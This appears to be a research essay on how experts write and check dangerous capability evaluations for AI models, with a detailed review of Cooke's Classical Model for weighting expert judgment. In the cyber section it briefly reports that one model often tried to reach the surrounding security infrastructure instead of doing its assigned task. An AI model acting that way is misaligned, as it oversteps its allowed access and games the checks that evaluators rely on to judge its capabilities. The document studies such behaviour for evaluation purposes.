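# Checking expert-written dangerous capability tests with structured expert judgment

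## What experts supply when they write a dangerous capability test

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Many of these tests deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with breaking into computer systems. AI developers and government institutes run them around the release of a new model, and developers publish the results in system cards or model reports. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other public tools. A cheaper and more common kind gives a list of questions or tasks, called items, directly to the model and counts how many it gets right.

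Specialists write the test items because few other people could. A virologist knows which laboratory steps tend to fail, and a security researcher knows which software flaws are hard to exploit. They use their judgment to decide what to ask, which answer is right, how hard the question is, and how good a written reply is. Any mistake in those judgments affects the score, so it matters how trustworthy the judgments are and whether structured expert judgment (any documented procedure for collecting, checking and combining experts' estimates) makes them more so.

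### Scores and safeguards

Developers have loosely tied test results to the protections they put around a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is similar, with levels called High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

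This wording sets no numerical cutoff, so a tester who sees a model score 55% on a set of virology questions cannot look up whether that counts as "significantly help". The commentary notes that OpenAI's framework does not go into the details of the tests, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold. People therefore have to use their judgment. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model has crossed a separate threshold, for automated AI research, now takes assessments "more subjective than we would like".

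These tests still affect how labs release models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed the CBRN threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the tests behind such decisions and found no strong evidence in them that a model could enable an amateur to develop a bioweapon. They also concluded that Anthropic was largely right to act, since the tests could not rule out that possibility either.

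Cyber followed the same course a year later. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet tighter security controls. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was over the threshold and that parts of its development and release had been delayed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework itself, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still sorts its biology and cyber tests by the threshold they inform. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have also fed into California's SB-53,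 New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The phrase "cannot rule out" fits these tests because a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little danger, as Ho and Berg argue, but a high score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, since real laboratory work is harder and messier than answering questions about it. Developers are therefore most likely to rely on low scores, so a fault in the test that lowers scores is more dangerous than one that raises them.

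### Writing, keying, rating and grading

A test item from a harmless field might read: "A baker stirs dried yeast into water at 70 °C, adds flour and the usual amount of salt, kneads the dough and leaves it in a warm kitchen. Two hours later it has not risen. What is the most likely cause?" The right answer is that the hot water killed the yeast. A multiple-choice version might include the salt, too little kneading and too short a wait as wrong answers.

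Experts first write the test items, which can make a poor test even if every fact in them is right. For example, fifty questions on yeast and none on ovens will not show whether a model could talk a beginner through baking a loaf. The writer may also give the answer away, say by always making the correct option the longest. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, that multiple-choice items may contain such patterns, which point a model towards the correct answer even if it lacks the relevant knowledge. Ho and Berg criticise ProtocolQA, a published biology test that asks the model to find artificial errors its writers put into public laboratory protocols. They argue that it is unclear how closely those errors resemble the ones people make, and that anyone working from the protocol could look up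 the correct version.

Then someone has to set the answer key, the answer or scoring guide that counts as correct. If the writer of the bread item believes that salt kills yeast in an ordinary dough, the key will be "the salt", and a model that correctly blames the water loses the mark. One such item hardly changes the score, but several can. Suppose a test has 100 four-option items, ten of them with a wrong key, and a model answers 62 correctly. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, the model loses about six marks on them and gains about one where its wrong answer happens to match the key, so it scores 57 instead of 62.

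A faulty answer key could decide the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. The model in the bread test would have reached that threshold with a correct key, but with the faulty one it falls short and looks safe. Such errors occur in practice, even in multiple-choice tests. The usual precaution is to have a second set of experts check the key independently. In another of the standard's invented examples, the developer discards the five questions on which the experts disagreed. Discarding disputed questions makes the key more reliable but may also remove some of the hardest questions.

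The 60% line comes from the third job, rating difficulty. In the same example, the line is the score of human novices (science undergraduates), and the developer also judges that the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. The argument depends on that second judgment, because a model that fails the easier task presumably cannot do the harder one. Sometimes a developer measures the novices' score by testing real people. When it has only an expert's estimate, the line can be wrong, because experts can be poor judges of what beginners know. For example, if the expert guesses that novices would get 60% when they would really get 40%, a model scoring 55% falls under the line, and the developer rules out a worrying capability in a model that comfortably beats the novices. If the expert instead thinks the items are harder for novices than they are, the line is too low, and the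 developer brings in costly safeguards that the evidence does not call for.

The last job is grading, which is needed when the model answers in its own words. For example, it might reply to the bread item, "The liquid was scalding. Start again with lukewarm water." A strict grader would give this reply no marks because it never mentions dead yeast, while a sensible one would give it full marks. A lax grader might also accept a vague answer such as "something was wrong with the yeast". McCaslin and colleagues describe both failures. Rigid criteria, such as rejecting an answer in different units, lower a capable model's score, and lenient criteria accept answers that a model could guess.

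The way graders settle disagreements also affects the score. A majority vote can overrule a dissenter who was right, and a single senior arbiter can have too much influence. Small panels are a particular worry. The standard cites a 2017 study by Shoufan and Damiani, which found especially poor agreement among information security experts when only a few took part. Many developers now use another AI model to grade answers, which is cheaper but introduces its own bias, since automated graders have been found to recognise and favour answers from models of their own family.

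### Tasks that a program can check

CBRN tests rely heavily on questions with a fixed answer. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in mid-2025. Written answers have become more common because they look more like real use. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open questions for its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the open version alongside a "multi-select" virology test. In multi-select items, several options may be correct, and the model has to find them all without knowing how many there are. Some test designers find these harder than open questions, where a language model's good prose can hide gaps in its knowledge. In all of these formats, experts decide which answers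 are correct.

Many cyber tasks don't need a person to grade the answers, because a program can record whether the model's code ran on the machine it was supposed to break into. OpenAI tested Astra this way with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%.

That removes most of the keying and grading, but experts still have to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty, and OpenAI's own account shows how much depends on those judgments. The company worried about contamination, the possibility that Astra's training data included the ExploitBench flaws, so it built a second set from 20 more recent ones. It also had experts lead assessments against a hardened browser and operating system. It based its conclusion on the automated and expert-led evidence together, so even a perfect score with a flawless automatic check was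 not enough to establish what the model could do.

A check on the end result also doesn't show how the model got there. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, another cyber evaluation. In 56% of runs, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. Astra never tried this. A program that checked only the output would count such a shortcut as a success if it happened to produce the expected output.

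### Agreement and validity

Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the test. The bread item may support "this model knows what kills yeast" but not "this model can teach a beginner to bake". *Measurement Without Validity (2026)*, a paper on evaluating AI agents, describes the kinds of evidence for validity. One is whether the items cover the whole skill or only the part that is easy to test. Another is whether scores correlate with an outside measure of the skill, such as the quality of the loaves. A third is whether scores correlate with results on related tests but not unrelated ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* warns that fluent or long-winded text can raise a score without any gain in the skill itself. This applies to any written answer from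 a language model.

A baking test can be checked by having people bake. A weapons test would have to be checked against an event that nobody wants to observe, and even harmless laboratory stand-ins are slow and expensive. Agreement among experts is much easier to obtain, but it gives only limited support for a test's validity. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report it, reasoning that high agreement between graders suggests a more reliable test and supports its validity. If two graders keep giving the same answer different marks, something is wrong with at least one of them or with the item. If they always give the same mark, they may both be right, or they may share a mistake, such as believing that salt kills yeast because they learned it from the same book.

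Even agreement between reviewers is harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose two reviewers each approve or reject the answer keys for the same 100 items. Each approves 90, and they reach the same verdict on 84.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

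Agreement of 84% sounds respectable. But imagine that both reviewers had skipped the reading and approved nine items in ten at random. They would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that there could have been:

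κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.11 is poor. In the table, the second reviewer rejected only two of the ten items that the first reviewer rejected, when one would be expected by chance. The second review therefore did very little to help find bad items.

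Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how often the reviewers approve items. If each reviewer had approved half the items and they had agreed on the same 84%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa can therefore be low for a test with very few bad items even when the reviewers are careful, so readers need the raw counts as well. Even with a kappa of 1, the two bakers would still be wrong about the salt, because kappa is calculated only from their opinions.

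There are two main kinds of structured expert judgment. In one, the analyst scores experts on questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will learn, and may then give more weight to the better scorers, as in Roger Cooke's Classical Model. In the other, a group of experts makes estimates, sees anonymous feedback on the group's answers and estimates again, as in the Delphi method. No public study appears to have used Cooke's weighting of experts to set the answer key or difficulty rating of a CBRN or cyber test, so the evidence on that approach has to come from other fields.

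## How experts are scored and weighted on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out the Classical Model in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts use it when experts disagree and a decision depends on numbers that nobody can yet measure, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Each expert answers the scored questions, called seed questions, alongside the real ones. The analyst then averages the experts' answers to the real questions, using weights based on their scores.

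Cooke built the method for quantities, while an answer key is usually a choice among options. Much less published work deals with choices.

### The calibration score

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. Suppose an analyst asks a baker how many tonnes of flour the town's bakeries used last year, and the baker answers 200, 300 and 500. The 200 is the 5% quantile, meaning the baker sees a 5% chance that the true figure is lower. The 300 is the 50% quantile, or median, meaning the baker thinks the true figure is equally likely to be lower or higher. The 500 is the 95% quantile, meaning the baker sees a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. If the baker judges uncertainty well, the true figure should fall between the 5% and 95% quantiles on nine questions in ten.

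The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the bins in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the shares s that the expert actually got on N seed questions and measures the gap:

T = 2N × Σ s · ln(s/p)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of T under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would show a gap at least this big by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that such an expert would rarely show so big a gap.

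Here is the calculation for two bakers, Anna and Ben, who each answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true value fell | p | Anna's count | Anna's s · ln(s/p) | Ben's count | Ben's s · ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
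| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0.044 | 10 | 0.751 |
| T (the sum times 20) | | | 0.89 | | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.002 |

Six of the ten true values fell outside Ben's ranges, when only about one should have. Anna's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). A perfect score of 1 is possible only with at least twenty questions, because 5% of ten is half a question.

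The score does not measure how close an expert's medians are to the true values. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts whose answers are the same, except that four of the second expert's medians are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.83 and the second only 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts in the lower bin, which changes the second expert's bin counts to 1, 6, 2 and 1. Too much caution also lowers the score. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, five below the median and five above, scores 0.55.

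Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into such differences. They suggest treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good calibration. But the differences still affect the weights. Calleo (2026) notes in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the weights depend on the numerical values of the scores, not just on their ranking. The expert with four perfect medians could end up with about half the weight of the other one.

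### From scores to weights

An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score. For one question it is

I = Σ p · ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the question's whole range that each bin covers. The analyst averages I over the questions. An expert who spreads the bins so that probability is even across the range scores zero, and one who packs a lot of probability into a small part of the range scores high. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate 0.55 for the answers 30, 50 and 70, and 1.14 for 40, 50 and 60, so halving the width roughly doubled the score. They also give 1.15 for 15, 17 and 75. That range is wide, but the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

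The whole range normally runs from the lowest to the highest number any expert gave, or to the true value if that lies further out, plus 10% at each end. One expert's extreme guess can therefore make the rest of the panel look better informed. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst can measure the range on a logarithmic scale instead.

An expert's raw weight is the product of the two scores, subject to a cut-off α on calibration:

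w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst divides each raw weight by the total so that the weights add up to one. Suppose Anna has an information score of 1 and Ben, whose ranges are narrower, has a score of 2. With no cut-off, Anna's raw weight is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 and Ben's is 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036, so Ben gets 0.4% of the total. He would need an information score of about 460 to match Anna's weight, and the highest that Hanea and Nane report among 322 experts in older studies is 3.81.

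Cooke intended calibration to affect experts' weights more than information does. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). Information therefore mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated. Of those 322 experts, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, which makes them more like Ben than Anna.

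The analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a probability distribution, spreading the probability evenly within each bin. The combined answer is the weighted average of these distributions. If Anna gives a 10% chance that flour use will pass some level next year and Ben gives 60%, equal weights produce 35%. The performance weights produce just over 10%, because Anna has nearly all the weight.

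Cooke describes three ways to set the cut-off. The analyst can try every possible value and keep the one that gives the combined panel the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The analyst can also use a fixed threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, which is simpler, or set the cut-off low enough that every expert gets some weight. In *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008), Cooke credits the statistician Simon French with the idea of optimising the cut-off. The theory behind the model required a cut-off but didn't specify its value. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers to keep everyone in. Cooke called that "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy" but said it had worked well in practice.

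Experts with zero weight still affect the result because their answers help set the range of each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which the optimised panel used only two experts. When the analysts removed a third expert, whose weight was zero, the panel's calibration score fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

In another version, called item weights, the analyst uses the information score for each question instead of the average. An expert who knows little about one question can give a wide range and so lose influence only on that question. This works only if experts can tell which questions they know little about. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item weights help more as experts get more training in probability.

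### Choosing the seed questions

The method assumes that people who judge uncertainty well on the seed questions will also do so on the real ones, so the choice of seeds matters a lot. Cooke and later authors sort seeds by subject and timing. A seed can come from the same field as the real questions or an adjacent one, and it can ask for a prediction or for a past fact that the experts don't know.

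Hanea and Nane consider predictions in the same field the best kind of question. For example, a panel estimating the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030 might meet in November and answer questions about figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Past facts from the same field are reasonably good, and so are predictions from an adjacent field. Past facts from an adjacent field are a last resort. In practice, analysts mostly use the two middle kinds, often drawing on confidential reports that the experts have not seen.

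Sometimes the right field has no data. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on how a parasite affects a species of oyster, a combination so new that nobody had measured it. The analysts wrote seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane admit that researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill on one such subject carries over to the next.

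Seeds also need the same format as the real questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts gave ranges for single quantities and also judged how strongly the quantities depended on each other. Experts who did better on one task tended to do worse on the other. Seeds shouldn't test memory, because the analyst wants to see how experts reason when they are unsure. Specialists who help write the seeds can't join the panel, because they have seen the answers. If the seeds are past facts and the experts work remotely, a facilitator should sit with them, over video if necessary, while they answer.

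Studies usually use ten seed questions. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) covers 49 studies that used between 7 and 21 seed questions, and 21 of the studies used exactly ten. Whether ten is enough is disputed. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test is that the expected number of observations in every bin should be at least five, though statisticians often settle for one. Cooke notes that with ten seed questions, the expected number is only 0.5 in each of the two outer bins. He accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because these differences are usually present and experts get tired.

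Critics have argued for more seeds, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports two of their estimates. The decision analyst Robert Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten seeds to perform well. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. No expert will answer that many questions, but the method can be useful without detecting such small differences. It has to tell Anna from Ben, and ten questions are enough for that. It can't reliably rank two experts who are both fairly good, although it will still give them different weights. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 seeds for a panel that meets for a day or more and has no more than 35 real questions, though they say this figure comes from experience, not proper studies. The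 number of seeds can also overstate how much information they provide if they share a common cause, such as one indicator measured in several regions.

### Does the score reward honesty?

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the stated probability and what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Some natural rules are not proper. For example, if the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain should say 100%. The expected score is then 0.7, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for saying 70%.

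Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the model's weights encourage experts to be honest on each question. Calleo lists him among critics who object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. The score depends only on the bin counts for the whole set of questions, so answers are not scored individually.

Cooke makes two points in reply. The first is that scoring each answer separately is the wrong goal, because rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. Nane and Cooke give the example of a forecaster who puts a 50% chance on heads for each of 100 coin tosses. Under the standard scoring rules, the forecaster gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

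Their other example compares two weather forecasters. Each gives a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with rain on exactly 5 days in the first group, 15 in the second, and so on. For the second forecaster, it rains on one day in each of the five lower groups and on 99 days in each of the five upper groups, so it almost never rains when this forecaster says 45%. Under the Brier score, a standard strictly proper rule in which lower is better, the second forecaster still does better, with 0.18 against 0.34. Cooke (2022) pities anyone who has to make decisions based on the second forecaster's predictions.

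The example is a weaker objection to the Brier score than it seems, because the badly calibrated forecaster is much better at telling wet days from dry ones, and the score rewards that. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will be wrong on only ten of the 1,000 days with that forecaster, compared with 250 with the well-calibrated one. Calibration matters when someone uses the probability itself. An insurer who priced rain cover at 45% for days with a 1% chance of rain would charge too much to attract many buyers. The Classical Model suits users like the insurer, which makes sense because its results go into risk calculations.

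Cooke proved that the product of calibration and information, with a cut-off, is asymptotically strictly proper. This means that as the number of seed questions grows, experts maximise their expected score only by giving quantiles that match their real beliefs. The proof assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent. It also requires a cut-off above zero, which is why Cooke was uneasy about Aspinall's practice of giving every expert some weight.

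But the theorem describes what happens as the number of questions approaches infinity, and this expert answered only ten. The expert's ranges contained all ten true values and scored 0.55. Deliberately spoiling two answers, so that one true value fell below its range and another above, would have raised the score to 0.83. There may be few experts who both understand the formula and want to cheat, but the theorem doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't provide the guarantee Clemen asked about, which concerned each separate question. Cooke thinks nobody should want that guarantee from a method for combining experts.

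With only ten seed questions, the chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation. Nane and Cooke have proposed a different calibration score for which they can calculate the exact distribution. They adapted it from a rule called the continuous ranked probability score. However, it gives the same mark to an expert whose estimates are always somewhat too high and one who errs by the same amount in both directions equally often.

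### Answers that are not quantities

Even whole numbers cause problems for the model. Hanea and Nane imagine asking an expert how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert's median is one, the only lower number available for the 5% quantile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Analysts usually handle such cases by adjusting the answers slightly. That doesn't work for a question like "which of these four options is correct?", because the options have no order and quantiles are therefore meaningless.

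Cooke's 1991 book does include a version for events that either happen or don't. The expert sorts the events into, say, ten probability bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. For each bin i, the analyst compares the share of events that happened, sᵢ, with the middle of the bin, pᵢ, and adds up the gaps:

T = Σ 2nᵢ × [sᵢ · ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) · ln((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))]

Here nᵢ is the number of events in the bin, and the calibration score is again a p-value, but from a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom. An entropy measure, which is low when an expert's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, replaces the information score. Hanea and Nane write that this version has rarely been used and that Excalibur, the standard software for the Classical Model, doesn't include it. They also warn against mixing quantities and discrete questions in one exercise, so seed questions about tonnes of flour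 couldn't be used to weight experts on multiple-choice questions.

The main obstacle is the number of seeds required. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, found only a couple of real applications of the discrete score. They quote a rule of thumb that the chi-square approximation is reliable when both nᵢpᵢ and nᵢ(1 − pᵢ) are at least 4 in every bin. The 0–10% bin alone then needs 80 seeds, and all ten bins together need 288, even if the expert spreads them perfectly across the bins.

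Hanea and Nane proposed an alternative score designed to need fewer questions. It compares the total number of events that happened with the total implied by the expert's probabilities, and it uses an exact distribution instead of the approximation. They tested it on forecasts of geopolitical events from a tournament started by a US intelligence research agency. Participants gave probabilities directly, and the researchers sorted these into bins afterwards. Eighty-four participants answered at least ten questions, and none answered more than 96.

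The results were unstable. For one participant with ten questions, Cooke's score was 0.20 with the chi-square approximation and 0.44 with a simulated distribution, while the new score was 0.86. Another participant, with 15 questions, scored above 0.9 on all three, although the forecasts matched the outcomes poorly. The paper concludes that the new score needs more work. Part of the problem must be that it compares only totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The weather forecaster who said 45% when it almost never rained would get full marks, because the forecasts implied 500 rainy days in total and there were 500.

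### Language models as the panel

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, July 2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions, with language models in place of human experts. The questions came from two public tests of academic and professional knowledge, MMLU, which has four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Each model had to state a probability for every option. Within each subject, the researchers used 20% of the questions as seed questions and the other 80% to measure the result, and they repeated everything with five random splits. They took the tests' own answer keys as correct, so the study shows how well a weighted panel reproduces a key, but not whether it could find a mistake in one.

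Zheng and Zhang call their method Cooke weighting, but it leaves out Cooke's p-value and his information score. They weight each model in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers on the seeds in a subject. This is equivalent to scoring each answer separately by the logarithm of that probability, which is a strictly proper rule, and then averaging the scores. Cooke has argued against basing weights on scores of this kind.

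It also spreads weight much more evenly than the Classical Model. A model with a geometric mean of 0.8 gets only twice the weight of one with 0.4, whereas the Classical Model gave Anna about 230 times Ben's weight. For the panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, average scores over all the MMLU-Pro subjects would give weights of about 41%, 35% and 24%, although GPT-5.4 answered 74% of the questions correctly and Claude 88%.

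With these three models, the weighting made little difference. On MMLU, a simple majority vote was 94.2% accurate, compared with 94.0% for Cooke weighting. On MMLU-Pro, Cooke weighting was the most accurate at 88.0%, but its lead over the best single model, at 87.8%, was smaller than the variation between the random splits.

The differences grew when Zheng and Zhang added four models, most of them weaker, to make a panel of seven. In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer that the method gave a probability above 0.7.

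| Method, panel of seven | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro confident errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude) | 93.5 | 88.0 | 3.3 |
| Majority vote | 92.3 | 84.2 | 5.0 |
| Equal weights | 92.1 | 83.8 | 1.8 |
| One log-score weight per model for all subjects | 93.3 | 87.0 | 1.8 |
| Weights from accuracy in each subject | 92.7 | 85.3 | 1.8 |
| Cooke weighting | 94.3 | 87.8 | 1.8 |

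Cooke weighting beat equal weights by two points on MMLU and four on MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, the harder test, Claude alone was marginally more accurate than the weighted panel of seven, but the panel made fewer confident errors. On MMLU, majority voting beat Cooke weighting on one measure of probability quality. Zheng and Zhang therefore call their method the "most balanced" and say that it did not win on every measure.

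Cooke weighting did best when the researchers deliberately added unreliable experts. In one experiment they combined the three real models with five artificial experts, some of which were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On the economics questions, equal weights got 67% right, a majority vote 72%, weights based on accuracy on the seed questions 86%, and Cooke weighting 89%. Cooke weighting therefore beat equal weights by 22 points but accuracy weights by only 3. The artificial experts failed in the way that weights by subject are designed to catch, and Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that real failures may be messier.

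Weighting models separately by subject takes many seed questions. On MMLU-Pro, with the panel of seven and five seeds per subject, Cooke weighting by subject scored 85.9%, less than the 86.5% from giving each model one weight for all subjects. With fifty seeds per subject, weighting by subject did better, scoring 87.4% against 86.8%. A language model can easily answer fifty extra questions in each subject, but a human panel can't, because people already find ten or fifteen tiring.

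## Whether weighted panels did better in past studies

Experts are weighted using only about ten seed questions, so the differences between their scores could be luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) checked this in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, using 49 studies from 2006 to 2019 on subjects from volcanoes and ice sheets to air traffic control and charity grants. Only 133 of the 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. Within a study, the best expert's score was usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

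Most panels had one or two experts who passed, so identifying them could be useful. Equal weighting needs no seed questions. Cooke and Goossens (2008) acknowledge in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that no mathematical theorem shows performance weighting to be better than equal weighting, so the case for it has to come from data.

### Testing the weights on fresh questions

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weighting with equal weighting on 45 earlier panels. Performance weighting beat both equal weighting and the best single expert in 27 of them. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert. Equal weighting did best in only one. But they scored the weighted panels on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. Performance weighting was therefore very unlikely to score worse, because the analyst picks the cut-off that maximises that same score.

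The best test would be to check the panels' estimates against the answers to the real questions once they are known. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that those answers were later collected for only two of the 45 panels and for none of 33 newer ones. They will probably remain rare, because people turn to experts when the data don't exist.

Cross-validation is the substitute. Suppose a study has ten seed questions. The analyst holds back two, calculates the weights from the other eight, and combines the experts' answers to the two held-back questions, once with those weights and once with equal weights. Each pair of combined answers gets a calibration score and an information score, as if it came from a single expert. The analyst repeats this for all 45 possible pairs of questions and averages the product of the two scores for each method. If the weighted panel's average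 is higher, performance weighting did better in that study.

The 80/20 split is a compromise. If the analyst trains on fewer questions, she can't tell the experts apart, and the weights look less like those of the full study. But testing on fewer questions makes it hard to tell the two combinations apart. Some researchers held back one question at a time, but Cooke objects that this is biased against performance weighting. If Ben got question 7 badly wrong, leaving it out improves his score, so he has more weight when the analyst tests the panel on question 7. An 80/20 split presumably has some of the same bias.

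Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the methods were equally good and the studies independent, the chance of 42 or more such results would be about one in 5.5 million. The studies aren't fully independent, since six dealt with grants to enrol children in health insurance, but luck is still a poor explanation. The performance-weighted panels' combined score was typically 1.63 times that of the equally weighted ones.

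The weighted panels did better because they gave narrower ranges, which made them more informative. They were somewhat worse at stating how uncertain they were, with a mean calibration of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. An average of 0.54 is very good, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only about 0.56 on two questions. Performance weighting seems to improve calibration when analysts score it on the seed questions that set the weights, but not when they score it on fresh questions. Colson and Cooke found that it had the better calibration in 26 of 33 studies when scored on the seed questions.

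In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs. The answers were figures that US agencies had not yet published. Only two experts received any weight. The weighted and equally weighted panels gave similar medians for the real questions, but the equally weighted panel's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider. The weights would therefore have added little for someone who needed a best guess, but would have given a narrower range to someone who needed to know how bad things could get. Across the 49 studies, though, these narrower ranges were also a bit less reliable.

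The method scores panels by multiplying calibration by information, so a separate measure is a useful check. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each panel's median was from the truth, which the weighting does not reward. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors about 1.58 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted version. Much of that difference does not come from weighting by performance, because combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median cut the ratio to about 1.2. The paper also doesn't describe splitting the seed questions for this comparison, so the weights may have been tested on the same questions used to set them.

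The size of the gain depended mostly on the best expert's calibration. In studies where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the weighted panel's combined score was 2.1 times the equal panel's, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. The numbers of experts and seeds mattered less. Nearly all of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed took place in person. Experts on a set of World Health Organization panels did not perform as well, possibly because those panels ran remotely.

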